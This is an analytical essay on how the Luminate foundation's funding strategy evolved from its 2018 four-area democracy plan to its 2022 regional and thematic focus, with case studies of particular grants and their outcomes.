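# Luminate's funding strategy since 2018: from four democracy programmes to technology and AI

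## How Luminate began and how it funds

Luminate is a foundation that supports work on democracy, rights, media and technology, mostly through grants to non-profits. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam established it in 2018. According to Luminate's *Who we are*, its mission is for all people, especially those from underrepresented groups, to have a real say in decisions about their own lives, and the information, rights and power they need for that.

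The Omidyars give and invest through several organisations, which together make up The Omidyar Group. There were seven in early 2019, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019). They included the Democracy Fund, which deals with American elections and civic life, First Look Media, which published the investigative site The Intercept, and Humanity United, which works on human trafficking and mass atrocities. The largest was Omidyar Network. The couple opened a conventional foundation after eBay went public in 1998 but found the form limiting, so in 2004 they set up Omidyar Network as a company that could invest in businesses as well as make grants. Luminate, the newest, came out of Omidyar Network.

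Funders in this field work from a theory of change, an account of how their spending should lead to the results they want. In democracy work, this takes many steps. A grant might pay for a website that publishes government contracts. Journalists or residents then have to read it, object to what they find, and be able to put pressure on the officials responsible. If any of those steps fails, the recipient can do everything it promised and still change nothing. Luminate has revised its theory twice. It ran four broad programmes from 2018, moved to two themes in three world regions in 2022, and has concentrated on digital technology since about 2024.

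### From government transparency to a separate organisation

Luminate's work began at Omidyar Network, which made its first grant for government transparency in 2006. The grant went to the Sunlight Foundation, an American non-profit that pressed for openness in state and local government. The date comes from Luminate's own timeline as of 2020, preserved in LittleSis' *Luminate*, an entry in a database of influential people and organisations. In 2010 Omidyar Network founded the Governance & Citizen Engagement initiative to do such work, preferably through technology. A year later the initiative helped fund the Open Government Partnership, through which governments make public commitments to openness. In 2012 it started work in Latin America and South East Asia and made its first American investments in civic technology, meaning software that residents use to deal with their governments.

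Stephen King led the initiative and became Luminate's first chief executive. In a 2019 interview with Alliance, a philanthropy magazine, he said the idea around 2010 and 2011 was that technology would be "a great liberalising force". People would get access to information, use it to hold their leaders accountable, and organise. The Arab Spring made this seem plausible, and the Obama administration and the Cameron coalition in Britain added to the sense that open data and open government were the future. By 2019 King thought the idea sounded "quite outmoded".

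Even before the mood changed, it was hard to tell how well the theory was working. According to the timeline that LittleSis preserved, 79 countries and 20 local governments had made 3,330 commitments through the Open Government Partnership by 2018, benefiting 2.5 billion people. The 3,330 figure counts promises, and the timeline doesn't explain how the 2.5 billion figure was calculated.

King said the 2016 Brexit vote, the election of Donald Trump that year and a wider rise in authoritarian and populist politics "checked that assumption". In 2017, before it changed its name, the initiative turned to the causes of falling public trust and committed $100 million to investigative journalism, tackling misinformation and hate speech, and helping citizens engage with governments. King announced the money at the Skoll World Forum in Oxford, according to Devex's *Omidyar commits $100M as interest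 in the future of the media grows*.

Legal preparations for a split had begun by the end of that year. The new charity dates from 21 December 2017, when it was called GCE Private Foundation, according to Luminate Foundation's *Financial Statements*. It became Luminate Foundation in August 2018, and the public launch followed in October.

King told Alliance magazine that Luminate separated from Omidyar Network for two main reasons. He and the board, which included Pierre Omidyar, had concluded that organisations resisting the rollback of freedoms needed a dedicated funder, and they wanted to be more flexible about the help they gave. Omidyar Network had offered what King called "one-size-fits-all" grants and investments, while recipients were asking for support with management, campaigning and advocacy. Less importantly, they also wanted to speak out more on the issues themselves. Stacy Donohue,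 then a managing director, gave much the same reasons in Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network*, stressing agility and an independent voice.

The need for a dedicated funder seems the most convincing reason for creating Luminate. Omidyar Network had just finished its first strategic review in ten years and was taking up the reform of capitalism, labour policy and the harms of technology, so a large programme on governance would have had to compete with these for attention. The wish to speak out does not explain much by itself, because Omidyar Network was becoming more outspoken in the same months. Inside Philanthropy reported that in autumn 2018 Omidyar Network backed a state ballot initiative for the first time, in Maine, and planned more political giving. More flexible grants did not obviously require a new organisation either.

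King told Alliance magazine that Luminate's team had already invested $306 million over ten years in about 230 organisations in 18 countries. He expected to provide around $60 million in grants and loans in 2019, about double the earlier average of roughly $30 million a year. Other figures from around the launch differ slightly; Government Technology reported 240 groups and roughly $320 million.

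### A charity and a company

Luminate has two legal entities, an arrangement King called a "dual chequebook". A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code makes the grants, and a limited liability company (LLC) invests for profit. In 2019 King said equity (shares in businesses) was "probably only about 15 per cent" of the portfolio.

The investments were in two of Luminate's four impact areas, independent media and civic empowerment. The other two were data and digital rights, and financial transparency. One recipient was SeeClickFix, an American company that sells local governments software that residents use to report services that have stopped working. Colab.re does similar business with Brazilian cities. Such companies have paying customers, but few investigative newsrooms or anti-corruption campaigns do, so most of Luminate's money had to go out as grants. By contrast, Omidyar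 Network had split its $1.4 billion of commitments roughly evenly between companies and non-profits by early 2019.

Luminate remained financially dependent on the Omidyars after its split from Omidyar Network. The accounts of Luminate Foundation list The Pierre M. Omidyar Trust as the source of its contributions. In 2022 the trust gave shares worth $35.2 million, for use in the following year, and in 2023 it gave none. Luminate Holdings LLC, a related company, supplied the charity with programme and administrative support and other services worth $12.6 million in 2022 and $11.0 million in 2023. The charity has no large endowment. Its assets were $59.7 million at the end of 2022 and $32.7 million a year later, and the tax data in Grantable's *Luminate Foundation Inc* put them at $11.0 million for 2024, a year in which it gave $22.5 million. The Omidyars therefore largely determine the size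 of the budget. These figures don't prove that they are winding Luminate down, since they can send money through other entities or make a new gift.

Using both a private foundation and an LLC also makes Luminate's funding harder to trace, because a foundation has to publish an annual tax return and an LLC does not. When Alliance magazine raised this, King pointed to a searchable database of grants and investments that Luminate was about to launch, its published strategy, and its reporting under the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a common standard for disclosing aid spending. Under its entry in the IATI Registry, Luminate can remove or anonymise details of grants that carry security risks, which is reasonable for a funder of journalists and activists.

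The charity's return still covers only part of Luminate's giving. Luminate's *Form 990-PF* reports $35.0 million in grants awarded in 2022. For a survey of its grantees the next year, Luminate reported total giving of $55 million. If the two figures cover the same period, some $20 million went out by another route, probably through the company. Open Charities' *Luminate Strategic Initiatives* lists a further entity, a British charity registered in January 2024 for Luminate's team on digital threats to democracy.

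### Unrestricted grants

King's main principle as a grant-maker was to give unrestricted grants "wherever possible and appropriate". Recipients can spend these grants as they choose, on salaries, rent or a new investigation, whereas a project grant pays for one agreed piece of work. King argued that non-profits lose too much time writing duplicate reports for several donors and arguing about whether they may spend money on staff and administration. He told Alliance magazine that he had seen the benefits of unrestricted grants over ten years and wished other funders would give them too.

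The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American non-profit, surveys grantees on behalf of their funders and compares the answers across more than 300 funders. Its *Luminate 2023 Grantee Perception Report* (2023) shows that King was right that Luminate gave unrestricted grants to a larger share of its grantees than most funders did. Of the 172 grantees approached, 113 replied, and 47% of those had unrestricted money, compared with 49% in 2020. The figure was 28% for the average funder and 42% for a group of 18 funders that Luminate had picked as its peers, including Ford, Hewlett and MacArthur. Luminate's lead over comparable foundations was therefore modest, and a little over half of its respondents still had restricted grants. It stood out more on long commitments, with 41% of respondents holding unrestricted grants of two years or more, which put it in the 93rd percentile.

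Grantees with restricted funding rated Luminate significantly higher on a few measures of understanding and communication, which is in some tension with the principle. The survey contains no explanation, but the difference could arise simply because a project grant gives both sides a shared plan to discuss.

The survey is also relevant to King's promise of more tailored help. In 2014, when the team was still part of Omidyar Network, grantees gave it 4.57 out of 7 for awareness of the challenges they faced, a poor score compared with other funders. The score rose to 5.55 by early 2020 and 5.66 in 2023. Only 28 grantees answered in 2014, and some of the improvement may have come before the split, but the rise is consistent with King's account of what recipients had been asking for. In 2023, 84% of grantees had received some help beyond money, compared with 58% at the average funder. One grantee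 nonetheless found Luminate's proposal requirements "more onerous than those of similar funders".

The median grant fell from $1 million in 2014 to $500,000 in 2020 and $290,000 in 2023, still well above the typical funder's $110,000. The typical Luminate grant also fell from 21% of a recipient's annual budget to 12%, and an unrestricted grant gives an organisation less freedom when it covers less of the budget.

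Luminate reported to the Center for Effective Philanthropy that all of its grants were by invitation in 2020, and 90% in 2023. King had described some open calls run with partners: one with the City University of New York for news outlets that wanted to start membership schemes, one for civic technology in Latin America, and one for independent media in South Africa. Otherwise, he relied on regional staff, most of whom came from the regions they covered, to spot opportunities.

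Luminate also had a rule to stay out of editorial decisions at the news organisations it funded. King said the grant agreements made this clear, and that Luminate encouraged outlets to adopt written editorial guidelines they could point to if anyone challenged them.

### Choosing countries

King and his colleagues decided early on not to try to cover the world, because even a generous budget would have been too thin. He listed their criteria for Alliance magazine:

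- **Population.** A better media environment in Nigeria, with some 180 million people, would probably have a greater effect than one in Guinea-Bissau.
- **Some democratic accountability.** King looked for regular elections, critical media and a civil society with partners to work with. Nigeria, Brazil and India qualified; North Korea and Eritrea did not.
- **Use of technology.** The team's expertise lay there, so it mattered how widely people used it.
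- **Ease of doing business.** This mattered for the for-profit investments.
- **Regional influence.** King called this "more nebulous", and gave it as the reason for working mainly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa within Africa.
- **Timing.** A political, social or economic change could open a chance to have more impact more quickly.

Luminate was founded to resist authoritarian government, but the second criterion ruled out the most completely authoritarian countries. King argued that a funder can do little without willing partners, which is hard to dispute for North Korea. As a result, Luminate works mainly in countries where people can still contest the direction of politics.

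Timing is the riskiest of the six criteria for choosing countries, because a political opening can end. The team went into Myanmar in 2013, during such an opening, but by 2019 King was already "less hopeful about its trajectory", and the army took power in February 2021. Ease of doing business is an odd criterion because it gave the investment side, about 15% of the portfolio, a say in the choice of countries.

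King also tried to work alongside other funders where he could. He said very few were active on governance, and named the Open Society Foundations, Hewlett, MacArthur and Ford. He also said that the funders supporting independent media met every six months to compare strategies.

### Leadership

King was chief executive of BBC Media Action, the BBC's international development charity, before he became a partner at Omidyar Network, according to the Nobel Prize's *Stephen King*. He ran Luminate for nearly seven years, until the end of 2024.

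Melanie Hui succeeded King on 1 January 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Luminate, a philanthropic organization, has announced that Melanie Hui will take over* (2025) credited King with support for more than 500 organisations. That total probably includes the 230 or so from the Omidyar Network years, as Luminate's earlier counts did. Hui had been at Luminate for five years and had led its work in Asia. Before that she was a vice president at the Chandler Foundation, where she helped to design the grant-making strategy, according to Council on Foundations' *Melanie Hui*. Her last task before taking over was a review of Luminate's global strategy, so she now has to carry out a plan she helped to shape.

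## The 2018–2022 plan and its four areas

Luminate based its first strategy as a separate organisation on the claim that, for a democracy to be healthy, people must be able to take part in decisions and have rights over data about them, officials must handle public money honestly, and the press must be free. Luminate concluded that a funder should support all four and vary the mix from country to country.

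The best argument for this position is that each of the four depends on the others. Publishing government contracts achieves little without reporters who are free to investigate them, and residents are less likely to protest about what the reporters find if the police are reading their messages. Luminate described the four as "connected areas that underpin strong societies" on a 2020 web page that LittleSis preserved. When Alliance magazine asked King which mattered most, he compared the question to choosing a favourite child.

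In *An evolving strategy for changing times*, King and his colleague Paige Nicol gave the plan four goals that applied to every area. Luminate would propose new norms for how individuals and institutions deal with each other, prepare civil society for what was coming, protect the gains of the previous decade, and prevent further erosion of the core elements of democracy. The last two goals are defensive, a marked change for a team that began in the optimism of 2010.

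Luminate also planned to change its methods. Staff would spend more time on direct advocacy for particular policies, and Luminate would take public positions, such as its call for a Bill of Data Rights. It would pay for strategic litigation, which uses court cases to change a law or practice as well as to win for one client, and for storytelling that might shift how people think about an issue. It would also support academic research and put more money into pooled funds, where several donors combine their grants and share what they know.

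King and Nicol wrote that Luminate would "dial up or down" each area by region. In one place it might support new digital rights groups, and in another, journalists who investigate money in politics. Regional teams could also work outside the four areas. The extra priorities for 2019 included immigration in the United States, public safety in Latin America, more power for young people in Africa, and participation in local communities and democracy in Western Europe.

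This makes sense when political conditions differ so much, but it risks spreading the money thinly. Much the same concern had led King to refuse to cover the whole world. Luminate had four areas and six regions, or 24 combinations before adding any regional priorities. An equal split of the $60 million that King expected to provide in 2019 would have given each combination $2.5 million. Luminate never planned to divide the money equally, so how thinly it was spread depended a lot on how much the regional teams were willing to leave out.

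### How evenly Luminate divided the money

King told Alliance magazine in 2019 that he saw "a reasonably even balance between the four". Luminate's *Strategic Plan 2018–2022* has figures for three of the areas from May 2014 to October 2018, when the team was still part of Omidyar Network. The averages below are the money divided by the number of organisations.

| Area | Money | Organisations | Of which for-profit | Average per organisation |
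|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Empowerment | $65 million | 52 | 18 | $1.25 million |
| Data & Digital Rights | $48 million | 36 | 0 | $1.33 million |
| Independent Media | $32 million | 41 | 9 | $0.78 million |

Civic Empowerment received twice as much as Independent Media, and media organisations got on average about three-fifths as much as organisations in the other two areas. Funding was also uneven over the whole decade, whatever Financial Transparency received. By 2020, Luminate had put over $150 million into 105 civic organisations, according to Amira El-Sayed's post on its website, *Tackling barriers to meaningful participation*. Luminate's funding for all areas then stood at just over $350 million for 277 organisations. Civic Empowerment therefore had roughly 43% of the money, where an even split would have given it 25%.

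King may still have been right about 2019. An even split of $60 million would have given each area $15 million. Civic Empowerment had already averaged about $14 million a year and Independent Media about $7 million, so Luminate could have reached a balance by doubling its media spending and holding its civic spending steady. That is plausible because part of the $100 million committed in 2017 was for investigative journalism, and King expected media and digital rights to "come to the fore" in 2019. He may also have been talking about opportunities more than spending.

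### Civic Empowerment

Until 2018 Luminate called this area Civic Technology. By then it had concluded that software alone could not do enough. Some governments were closing the spaces where people might have used it, and others had used data and digital tools to restrict people's rights.

Luminate now planned to support offline organising and campaigning alongside the software, give priority to groups that went unheard, and put safeguards ahead of inventions. It would also avoid "neutral platforms" that people could use to organise for harmful causes. This rule required Luminate to judge causes as well as tools, and it is hard to apply. Luminate's grants list includes support for the Argentine branch of Change.org, a petition site, though the grant may be older than the rule.

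For each area Luminate published working hypotheses, with examples of evidence that would support or contradict them. In Civic Empowerment the main hypothesis was that tools combined with offline work would lead more people to participate, and in more meaningful ways. Luminate would see success if a wider range of people had a say in decisions. The hypothesis would be disproved if people chose not to engage despite having better tools, or if governments ignored them when they did. Another hypothesis was that digital public services would make governments more responsive as long as individual rights were protected. Evidence that governments were violating rights for the sake of efficiency would count against it. Luminate also expected support for the wider field to keep new ideas coming, and would reconsider if it produced more and more tools that few people wanted or would pay for.

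Luminate was right to write down in advance what would change its mind, but its tests have no thresholds. In any given year, some governments listen to residents and others ignore them, so a reader in 2022 could have found evidence for either conclusion.

King's example of a grantee was Nossas, a Brazilian organisation that gives residents tools to run campaigns aimed at local government. He told Alliance magazine that, around the time of the Rio Olympics, parents and neighbours used these tools to stop the closure of a high-performing school that served poorer families. Luminate's *Nossas* credits the organisation with a role in other changes, including a bill to keep people with corruption convictions out of public posts, the end of a tax on solar panels, and a 24-hour police station for women. It also reports that 36% of Nossas's campaigns in Rio dealt with the priorities of poor districts,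 while 13% came from the affluent South Zone.

These results are stronger evidence about Nossas than about Luminate. Nossas began in Rio in 2011 as Meu Rio, and Luminate gave it $480,000 in 2016 to expand beyond the city. Better evidence of that grant's effect is that Nossas went on to work in nine cities. Civic Tech Field Guide's *O Nossas impulsiona o ativismo solidário e democrático no Brasil* (2021) lists two more Luminate grants, of $1 million and $475,000, but gives no dates, so some of the money may have helped with the earlier campaigns.

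In 2020 Luminate redefined the area again. According to El-Sayed, it now aimed to remove four barriers to participation: unequal access to public services, discrimination against marginalised groups, threats to dissent, and unjust power structures. New grants went to the Human Dignity Trust, which challenges laws that criminalise LGBT people, and to Asylum Access, which works on refugees' rights. Luminate also set up a fund for internet freedom with the Ford Foundation.

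El-Sayed described the framework as "broad by design", so that regional teams could interpret it. Two years after its first plan, Luminate's largest area had become harder to tell apart from general human rights funding, because nearly any human rights group could fit under one of the four barriers. Internet freedom also overlapped with Data & Digital Rights, which already covered internet shutdowns and encryption.

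### Data & Digital Rights

This area began as Open Data in 2014 and became Data Governance in 2016. Open data meant getting governments to publish the data they held. By 2018 Luminate was equally concerned with the data that governments and companies held about people. It considered openness and privacy compatible because both come from a wish for control over one's own life.

Luminate therefore widened the area to data rights, "including privacy & AI ethics". AI was a small part of the plan, though the list of grants includes the Partnership on AI, which develops shared good practice for the technology, and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank whose subjects included the impact of AI. Luminate also added a campaign on digital threats to democracy, its phrase for harms such as disinformation, hate speech and manipulation carried out through digital technology.

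The first hypothesis was that technology would serve people better if they had a say in its design. Luminate would doubt this if people spoke up, institutions did not respond, and people became less likely to try again. The second was that policymakers would regulate more effectively if they understood the power of those who control data and had workable proposals to consider. The third was that if Luminate strengthened the institutions behind a society's data and digital infrastructure, they would respond better to the public, and politicians and companies would listen to them. Luminate would consider this disproved if the organisations it had built up failed to become self-sustaining and collapsed.

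The second hypothesis is the most open to challenge, because it treats weak regulation largely as a shortage of evidence and well-drafted policies. Policymakers may have both and still hold back because they fear losing investment or because companies lobby them. Luminate's example of success was governments adopting policies its grantees had drafted, but that could happen without any company changing its behaviour. Luminate gave a better example of what would disprove the hypothesis. It would think again if other countries did not follow European laws, or if companies paid their fines and carried on as before, which anyone can check after a law comes into force.

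For this area King chose Privacy International, a British group that campaigns against unlawful surveillance. He told Alliance magazine that it was combating the Ugandan government's use of illegal surveillance equipment and had helped to tighten European Union rules on companies that export such technology to repressive governments. Only the second claim describes a result. Both rest on King's word, and he didn't say what Luminate's money had paid for. Many groups and governments influence any EU regulation, so "helped" could mean a decisive contribution or a minor one.

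### Financial Transparency

Financial Transparency replaced a programme called Fiscal Governance, and Luminate was more open about an earlier mistake here than in the other three areas. The old programme had promoted transparency about "total resource flows", on the theory that officials would be much more likely to spend public money well if citizens could see all of it coming in from taxes, aid and oil revenues. Luminate records grants to groups such as the Financial Transparency Coalition, which works against illicit flows of money, and the Global Initiative for Fiscal Transparency.

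Luminate concluded that this had not gone well. Global Integrity, an American non-profit that works on corruption and governance, largely agreed in its response to the new strategy. It said funders and campaigners had concentrated on global norms and technical data standards and lost touch with what people in each country needed. Global Integrity still thought it worth connecting data on taxes, budgets and contracts if the work started from local problems. Global Integrity's writer disclosed a stake, having promoted the original idea at the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group that later received Omidyar Network money for it.

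Under the new strategy, Luminate put more weight on enforcement through litigation, legislation and institutional reform. One reason was the risk of what Ory Okolloh, a managing director at Luminate, called "informed disenchantment", in which citizens learn about wrongdoing, see nobody punished, and stop caring. Global Integrity welcomed the change but thought Luminate had paid too little attention to the gap between passing a law and implementing it, which persists when powerful people benefit from leaving the law unused.

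One of Luminate's grantees disagreed with the diagnosis. Albert van Zyl, of the International Budget Partnership's South African office, and Dustin Kramer, a South African campaigner, replied to Okolloh in Luminate's *Transparency and corruption are not always what they appear to be*. They argued that people lose heart because the information they get is too general, and that campaigners are too quick to blame corruption.

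Their evidence came from social audits, in which residents check a public service against the commitments in the government's budgets and contracts. Residents of 11 informal settlements in Ekurhuleni, near Johannesburg, audited their chemical toilets. The organisers worked out which officials were responsible and involved them from the start. The council then rewrote a $110 million sanitation contract that covered 600,000 people. In eThekwini, a city with a reputation for serious corruption, an audit of communal washing blocks found that the responsible officials had not known how bad the blocks were, and they began repairs once they found out.

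Van Zyl and Kramer were reporting on their own side's projects, which the European Union and the Open Society Foundation for South Africa also funded. Even so, the two cases are a serious objection to relying on litigation, because residents needed the officials' cooperation and a court case would have made it harder to get.

Wider research partly supports Luminate's doubts about disclosure. International Budget Partnership's *State of the field review fiscal transparency and accountability* (2018) concluded that publishing budget data is not enough by itself, and that governments respond to organised pressure. But Open Government Partnership's *When Do Open Budgets Transform Lives* (2022) found that the best-documented effects of fiscal openness were less corruption and voters who were better able to hold politicians to account. Both organisations promote open government and have received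 money from Luminate or its predecessor, so neither is neutral. Their findings are compatible if openness works mainly where voters or organised residents can act on it. That would be a good reason to change how transparency is funded, but a weaker reason to stop funding it, as Luminate largely decided to do in 2022, according to its *Ensuring everyone can help shape society*.

King named one grantee, Global Witness, which investigates corruption in oil, mining and forestry. Alliance magazine reported in 2019 that Luminate had given it another $4 million, for a total of $9.2 million, all of it unrestricted according to Okolloh. ImpactAlpha's *Luminate injects $4 million in anti-corruption organization Global Witness* reported that the previous commitment, three years earlier, was $4.8 million.

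King said its investigations had "directly led to the trial and prosecution of corrupt officials". His example was a six-year investigation into OPL 245, a Nigerian offshore oilfield that Shell and Eni bought in 2011 for $1.3 billion. Italian prosecutors alleged that $1.1 billion of this went on bribes to politicians and middlemen. When King spoke, the companies and several executives were on trial in Milan.

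In March 2021 the court acquitted both companies and 13 other defendants, as DW's *Shell, Eni acquitted in Nigerian corruption case* (2021) reported. According to Global Witness' *Shell Eni court ruling must be appealed*, the judges accepted that the movement of nearly half a billion dollars into untraceable cash was circumstantial evidence of something illicit. But a conviction required proof of a corrupt agreement between the parties, and the judges found none. Global Witness and its allies called this bar "impossibly high".

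The acquittals became final in July 2022. *OPL 245 Offshore Field* (Parodi and Faieta, 2022) reports that the attorney general handling the appeal dropped it at the opening hearing and told the court that the case had "no basis". Nigeria's claim for compensation continued after the criminal case ended, but in March 2026 Eni announced that it and the Nigerian government had settled all claims over the field (Eni, 2026). The deal also converted the old licence into new ones for development and exploration.

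In June 2026, Italy's highest court overturned the convictions of two of the prosecutors, whom a lower court had found guilty of failing to file documents that might have helped Eni (Reuters, *Italy's top court clears Milan prosecutors in Eni Nigeria case*). The ruling did not change the acquittals of Shell and Eni.

Global Witness helped to bring a huge and obscure deal into open court, which few campaign groups manage. But Luminate's new strategy was supposed to go beyond exposure and achieve enforcement, and its leading example failed to do that. The loss shows how much a funder can spend on a case whose verdict it can't control, although one defeat doesn't discredit litigation in general.

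Luminate's contribution is hard to isolate because nobody can match unrestricted money to a single investigation and there were other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Global Witness* (2016), for example, records an $850,000 grant for Global Witness's work on corruption in the extractive and financial sectors.

### Independent Media

The media programme was newer than the others, and Luminate changed the programme's methods more than its subject. Luminate saw falling trust in journalism, growing attacks on press freedom, and an advertising model that damaged quality and helped misinformation spread. It planned to fund more cross-border investigations, find out which remedies for misinformation work, defend press freedom in court, and test new ways for news organisations to earn money.

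Luminate set more concrete tests here than in Civic Empowerment. It would doubt its support for litigation if it lost a high proportion of the cases it backed, and its support for new business models if it did not have a larger number of profitable media companies in 2022 than in 2018. It would consider its work on misinformation a failure if there were no significantly better solutions.

Luminate set an easier test for investigative journalism. Its example of success was "ground-breaking pieces of journalism that hold power to account", so a grantee could pass largely by publishing. Its example of disproof was expensive journalism with no attributable effect on those in power. An investigation that was reported worldwide but changed nothing could have met both descriptions.

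The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) clearly met the first. It coordinated the reporting on the Panama Papers and the Paradise Papers, two huge leaks of documents about offshore companies and wealth. King told Alliance magazine that Luminate had been "a big supporter", but he didn't say how much it gave or what its support achieved. ICIJ was a strong candidate for funding because the work needed a central organisation that no single newspaper would pay for, but it is much less clear how far ICIJ depended on Luminate.

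The Correspondent, which the plan had named as an investment in membership, was Luminate's best-known failure in this area. The idea of membership was that readers who trusted a news site would pay for it, so it would not need advertising. De Correspondent, a Dutch site, already worked this way and wanted to launch an English-language version. In 2018 Luminate financed the crowdfunding campaign with a $950,000 convertible loan, which a lender can later exchange for shares. The campaign raised $2.6 million but cost $1.8 million to run, according to Nieman Lab's *The Correspondent, De Correspondent's English-language site, is shutting down on Dec. 31* (2020).

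The site started publishing in September 2019. In the summer of 2020, Luminate and a Dutch foundation put in another €800,000 to keep it going. The founders had set out three worst-case scenarios at that point, and by the end of October all three had happened. Fewer than 30% of the founding members renewed, more of the other members were leaving, and the average fee was €43 a year when the founders had counted on €70. The number of paying members fell from about 55,000 to 20,000. The founders projected a loss of €900,000 for 2021 on revenue of €1 million. They closed the site at the end of December 2020 and did not repay Luminate.

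Membership may still be a workable model. Many members who left mentioned the pandemic and money problems, and the founders had also damaged the trust the model depended on. They had promised a New York headquarters during the campaign and then ran the site from the Netherlands, which their first American employee called "a betrayal". The Dutch parent remained sustainable, according to a staff memo by its co-founder Ernst-Jan Pfauth. The model had worked for a national audience with a shared language and news, and Luminate had bet that it would also work for readers in more than 140 countries.

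## The 2021–2022 move to two themes and three regions

In August 2021, less than three years after its launch, Luminate announced that its priorities had "become too numerous" and that by the end of 2023 it would end all its funding for domestic work in the United States, Western Europe, and Central and Eastern Europe. It would concentrate on Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, where it already had large portfolios. Groups in the US and Europe could still get money for work with global or cross-border effects.

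Luminate had started developing a new strategy only two months earlier, so it chose where to work before it chose its themes. King announced the new themes in early 2022, along with a second cut, this one to most of the funding for financial transparency. Luminate published its *Strategic Plan 2022-2027* later that year.

King argued that power was concentrating among a few people who used it to protect their own interests and repress anyone who challenged them. King concluded that Luminate should help the people with the least say, and that it could do the most where it already knew the organisations and the politics. This is a strong case, because someone deciding whether to back a youth movement in Nigeria needs to know who leads it and who opposes it, and a funder takes a long time to learn this.

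Grantees' ratings offer some support for it. In 2020 they gave Luminate 5.24 out of 7 for understanding their local communities and 4.52 for its impact on them, according to the Center for Effective Philanthropy. In 2023 the scores rose to 5.67 and 5.42. But the Center surveyed the departing grantees separately that year, so some of the rise may come from a change in who answered. Luminate's score for community impact was still lower than most funders'.

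Luminate offered no evidence that its American and European work had done badly. It attributed the exits solely to its "need for greater focus". This explanation protected departing grantees' reputations but gave outsiders no results to check the decision against. The Hewlett Foundation's transparency team was more open when it revised its strategy. According to Candid's *Opening up on funder strategy*, the team published a review of its field and an evaluation, and held webinars to explain the changes, though this took a lot of staff time.

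### Two themes and four outcomes

Luminate's first theme, Participation & Dissent, covers help for journalists and activists who face surveillance, censorship or attack, and efforts to remove barriers that keep people out of politics, such as discriminatory rules on identity documents. The second, Information Ecosystems, covers investigative journalism, disinformation, freedom of expression, and the data practices and algorithms of online platforms.

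The old areas fit into the new themes roughly as follows:

| Area in the 2018 plan | Place in the 2022 plan |
|---|---|
| Civic Empowerment | Mostly Participation & Dissent |
| Independent Media | Mostly Information Ecosystems, with the protection of journalists under Participation & Dissent |
| Data & Digital Rights | Split between the two themes |
| Financial Transparency | Mostly ended, though investigative journalism about corruption could still qualify |

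Luminate set two outcomes for each theme, to work towards over five years:

- Underrepresented groups have more say in the issues that affect their societies.
- People can organise, express political views and challenge power safely and effectively.
- The information that shapes people's views is more accurate and independent, and reflects the perspectives of underrepresented groups.
- Public debate is better informed and less polarised.

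Researchers can measure parts of this by counting the women and minority members in a parliament, recording attacks on journalists, and running repeated surveys on how much supporters of rival parties dislike each other. But Luminate included no baselines or targets in the plan. It again promised to test hypotheses but, unlike in 2018, did not include them, so outsiders could not check them.

Even with good measurements, it would be hard to say what Luminate had contributed. The nine countries it chose have about a billion people, so its total giving of $55 million, as reported for the 2023 survey, would come to about five cents per person. An election or an economic crisis will affect polarisation far more than spending on that scale. The outcomes can also conflict, because a protest movement that succeeds in challenging power may make public debate more divisive, at least for a while.

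In 2023 the Center for Effective Philanthropy asked grantees how much impact they thought Luminate was having on each outcome. Average ratings ranged from 5.46 out of 7 for public debate to 5.82 for information. These are early opinions from organisations Luminate had funded, and they can't establish whether debate or information had improved.

### Nine countries and a global team

The Africa team would work in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the Asia team in Indonesia and Malaysia, and the Latin America team in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. Before the change, Luminate had supported 348 organisations in 17 countries, according to APC, a network of groups that work on internet rights.

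Each regional team set its own priorities, but they were similar. All three wanted excluded groups to have more political representation or influence, civil society to be safer, and information to be more reliable. Between them, they also prioritised youth leadership, social movements and the reach of independent journalism.

The early grants King named in *Our new strategy* went to Namati, which helps Kenyans get identity documents; SAFEnet, which tackles disinformation in Indonesia; and Cuestión Pública, a digital news outlet in Colombia. Luminate also gave $300,000 over two years to Scrolla.Africa, a news service for mobile phones.

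A new Global Programmes team made grants that crossed regions. It also tried to change what Luminate called the "rules of the game", meaning international norms, flows of funding and global governance. Luminate Strategic Initiatives (LSI), a separate team, dealt with digital threats to democracy, mainly in Europe and the US.

Luminate never stopped funding work in Europe altogether. In 2022 it gave $52,000 towards an annual conference run by EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, and the European AI & Society Fund, a pan-European fund, announced a much larger grant in *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*. Groups working on European policy could still apply, but those working on British or German politics generally could not.

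### Breadth against focus

Most of the narrowing in the new plan was geographical. Its two themes and three regions made six combinations, down from 24 in the first plan, but the themes were wider than the old areas, and Luminate listed 17 priorities across its five teams. Participation & Dissent, for example, could cover a legal charity for refugees, a security trainer for journalists and a youth movement.

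Luminate's median grant kept falling, and the number of active grants per programme employee rose from 10 to 15 between the 2020 and 2023 surveys. One would expect the opposite from a more focused funder, but the 2023 survey covered grants active in 2022, when the plan had barely begun. The typical grantee's budget also fell, from $1.5 million in 2020 to $1.0 million, which may explain part of the fall in grant size.

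The two plans differ most on whether a funder has to support every part of a healthy democracy itself. In 2018 Luminate argued that its four areas depended on each other. Even if they do, Luminate could drop one as long as another funder supported it.

This was a risky assumption for financial transparency. TAI, a group of donors who fund work on transparency and accountability, lists $159 million of grants from Luminate in its database, which covers more than financial transparency. That is nearly a quarter of the total from six funders, and only Ford gave more. The other large donors' plans were also changing. According to TAI's *2022 Annual Report*, Hewlett launched a new strategy in the same year, the Open Society Foundations had postponed theirs, and Ford was about to start a new cycle.

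The cut is also in tension with King's argument about concentrated power, since officials who can hide stolen money can use it to stay in office. One departing grantee recalled that Luminate wanted projects that affected "individual end-users", and called this unrealistic "if you want to fight corruption". Luminate also made the cut less than four years after its 2018 move from disclosure towards enforcement.

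Some grants continued after the announcement. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's $232,500 in funding for work on illicit financial flows lasted until November 2024, according to its *Grants & Donors* (2024).

The field's gains were not secure in 2022, and it has since suffered a serious reversal in the US. In August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted American companies from reporting their real owners and announced that it would delete the information they had already filed, according to beSpacific's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). There is no evidence that Luminate's departure contributed to this, and its grants might not have prevented it.

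### The International Fund for Public Interest Media

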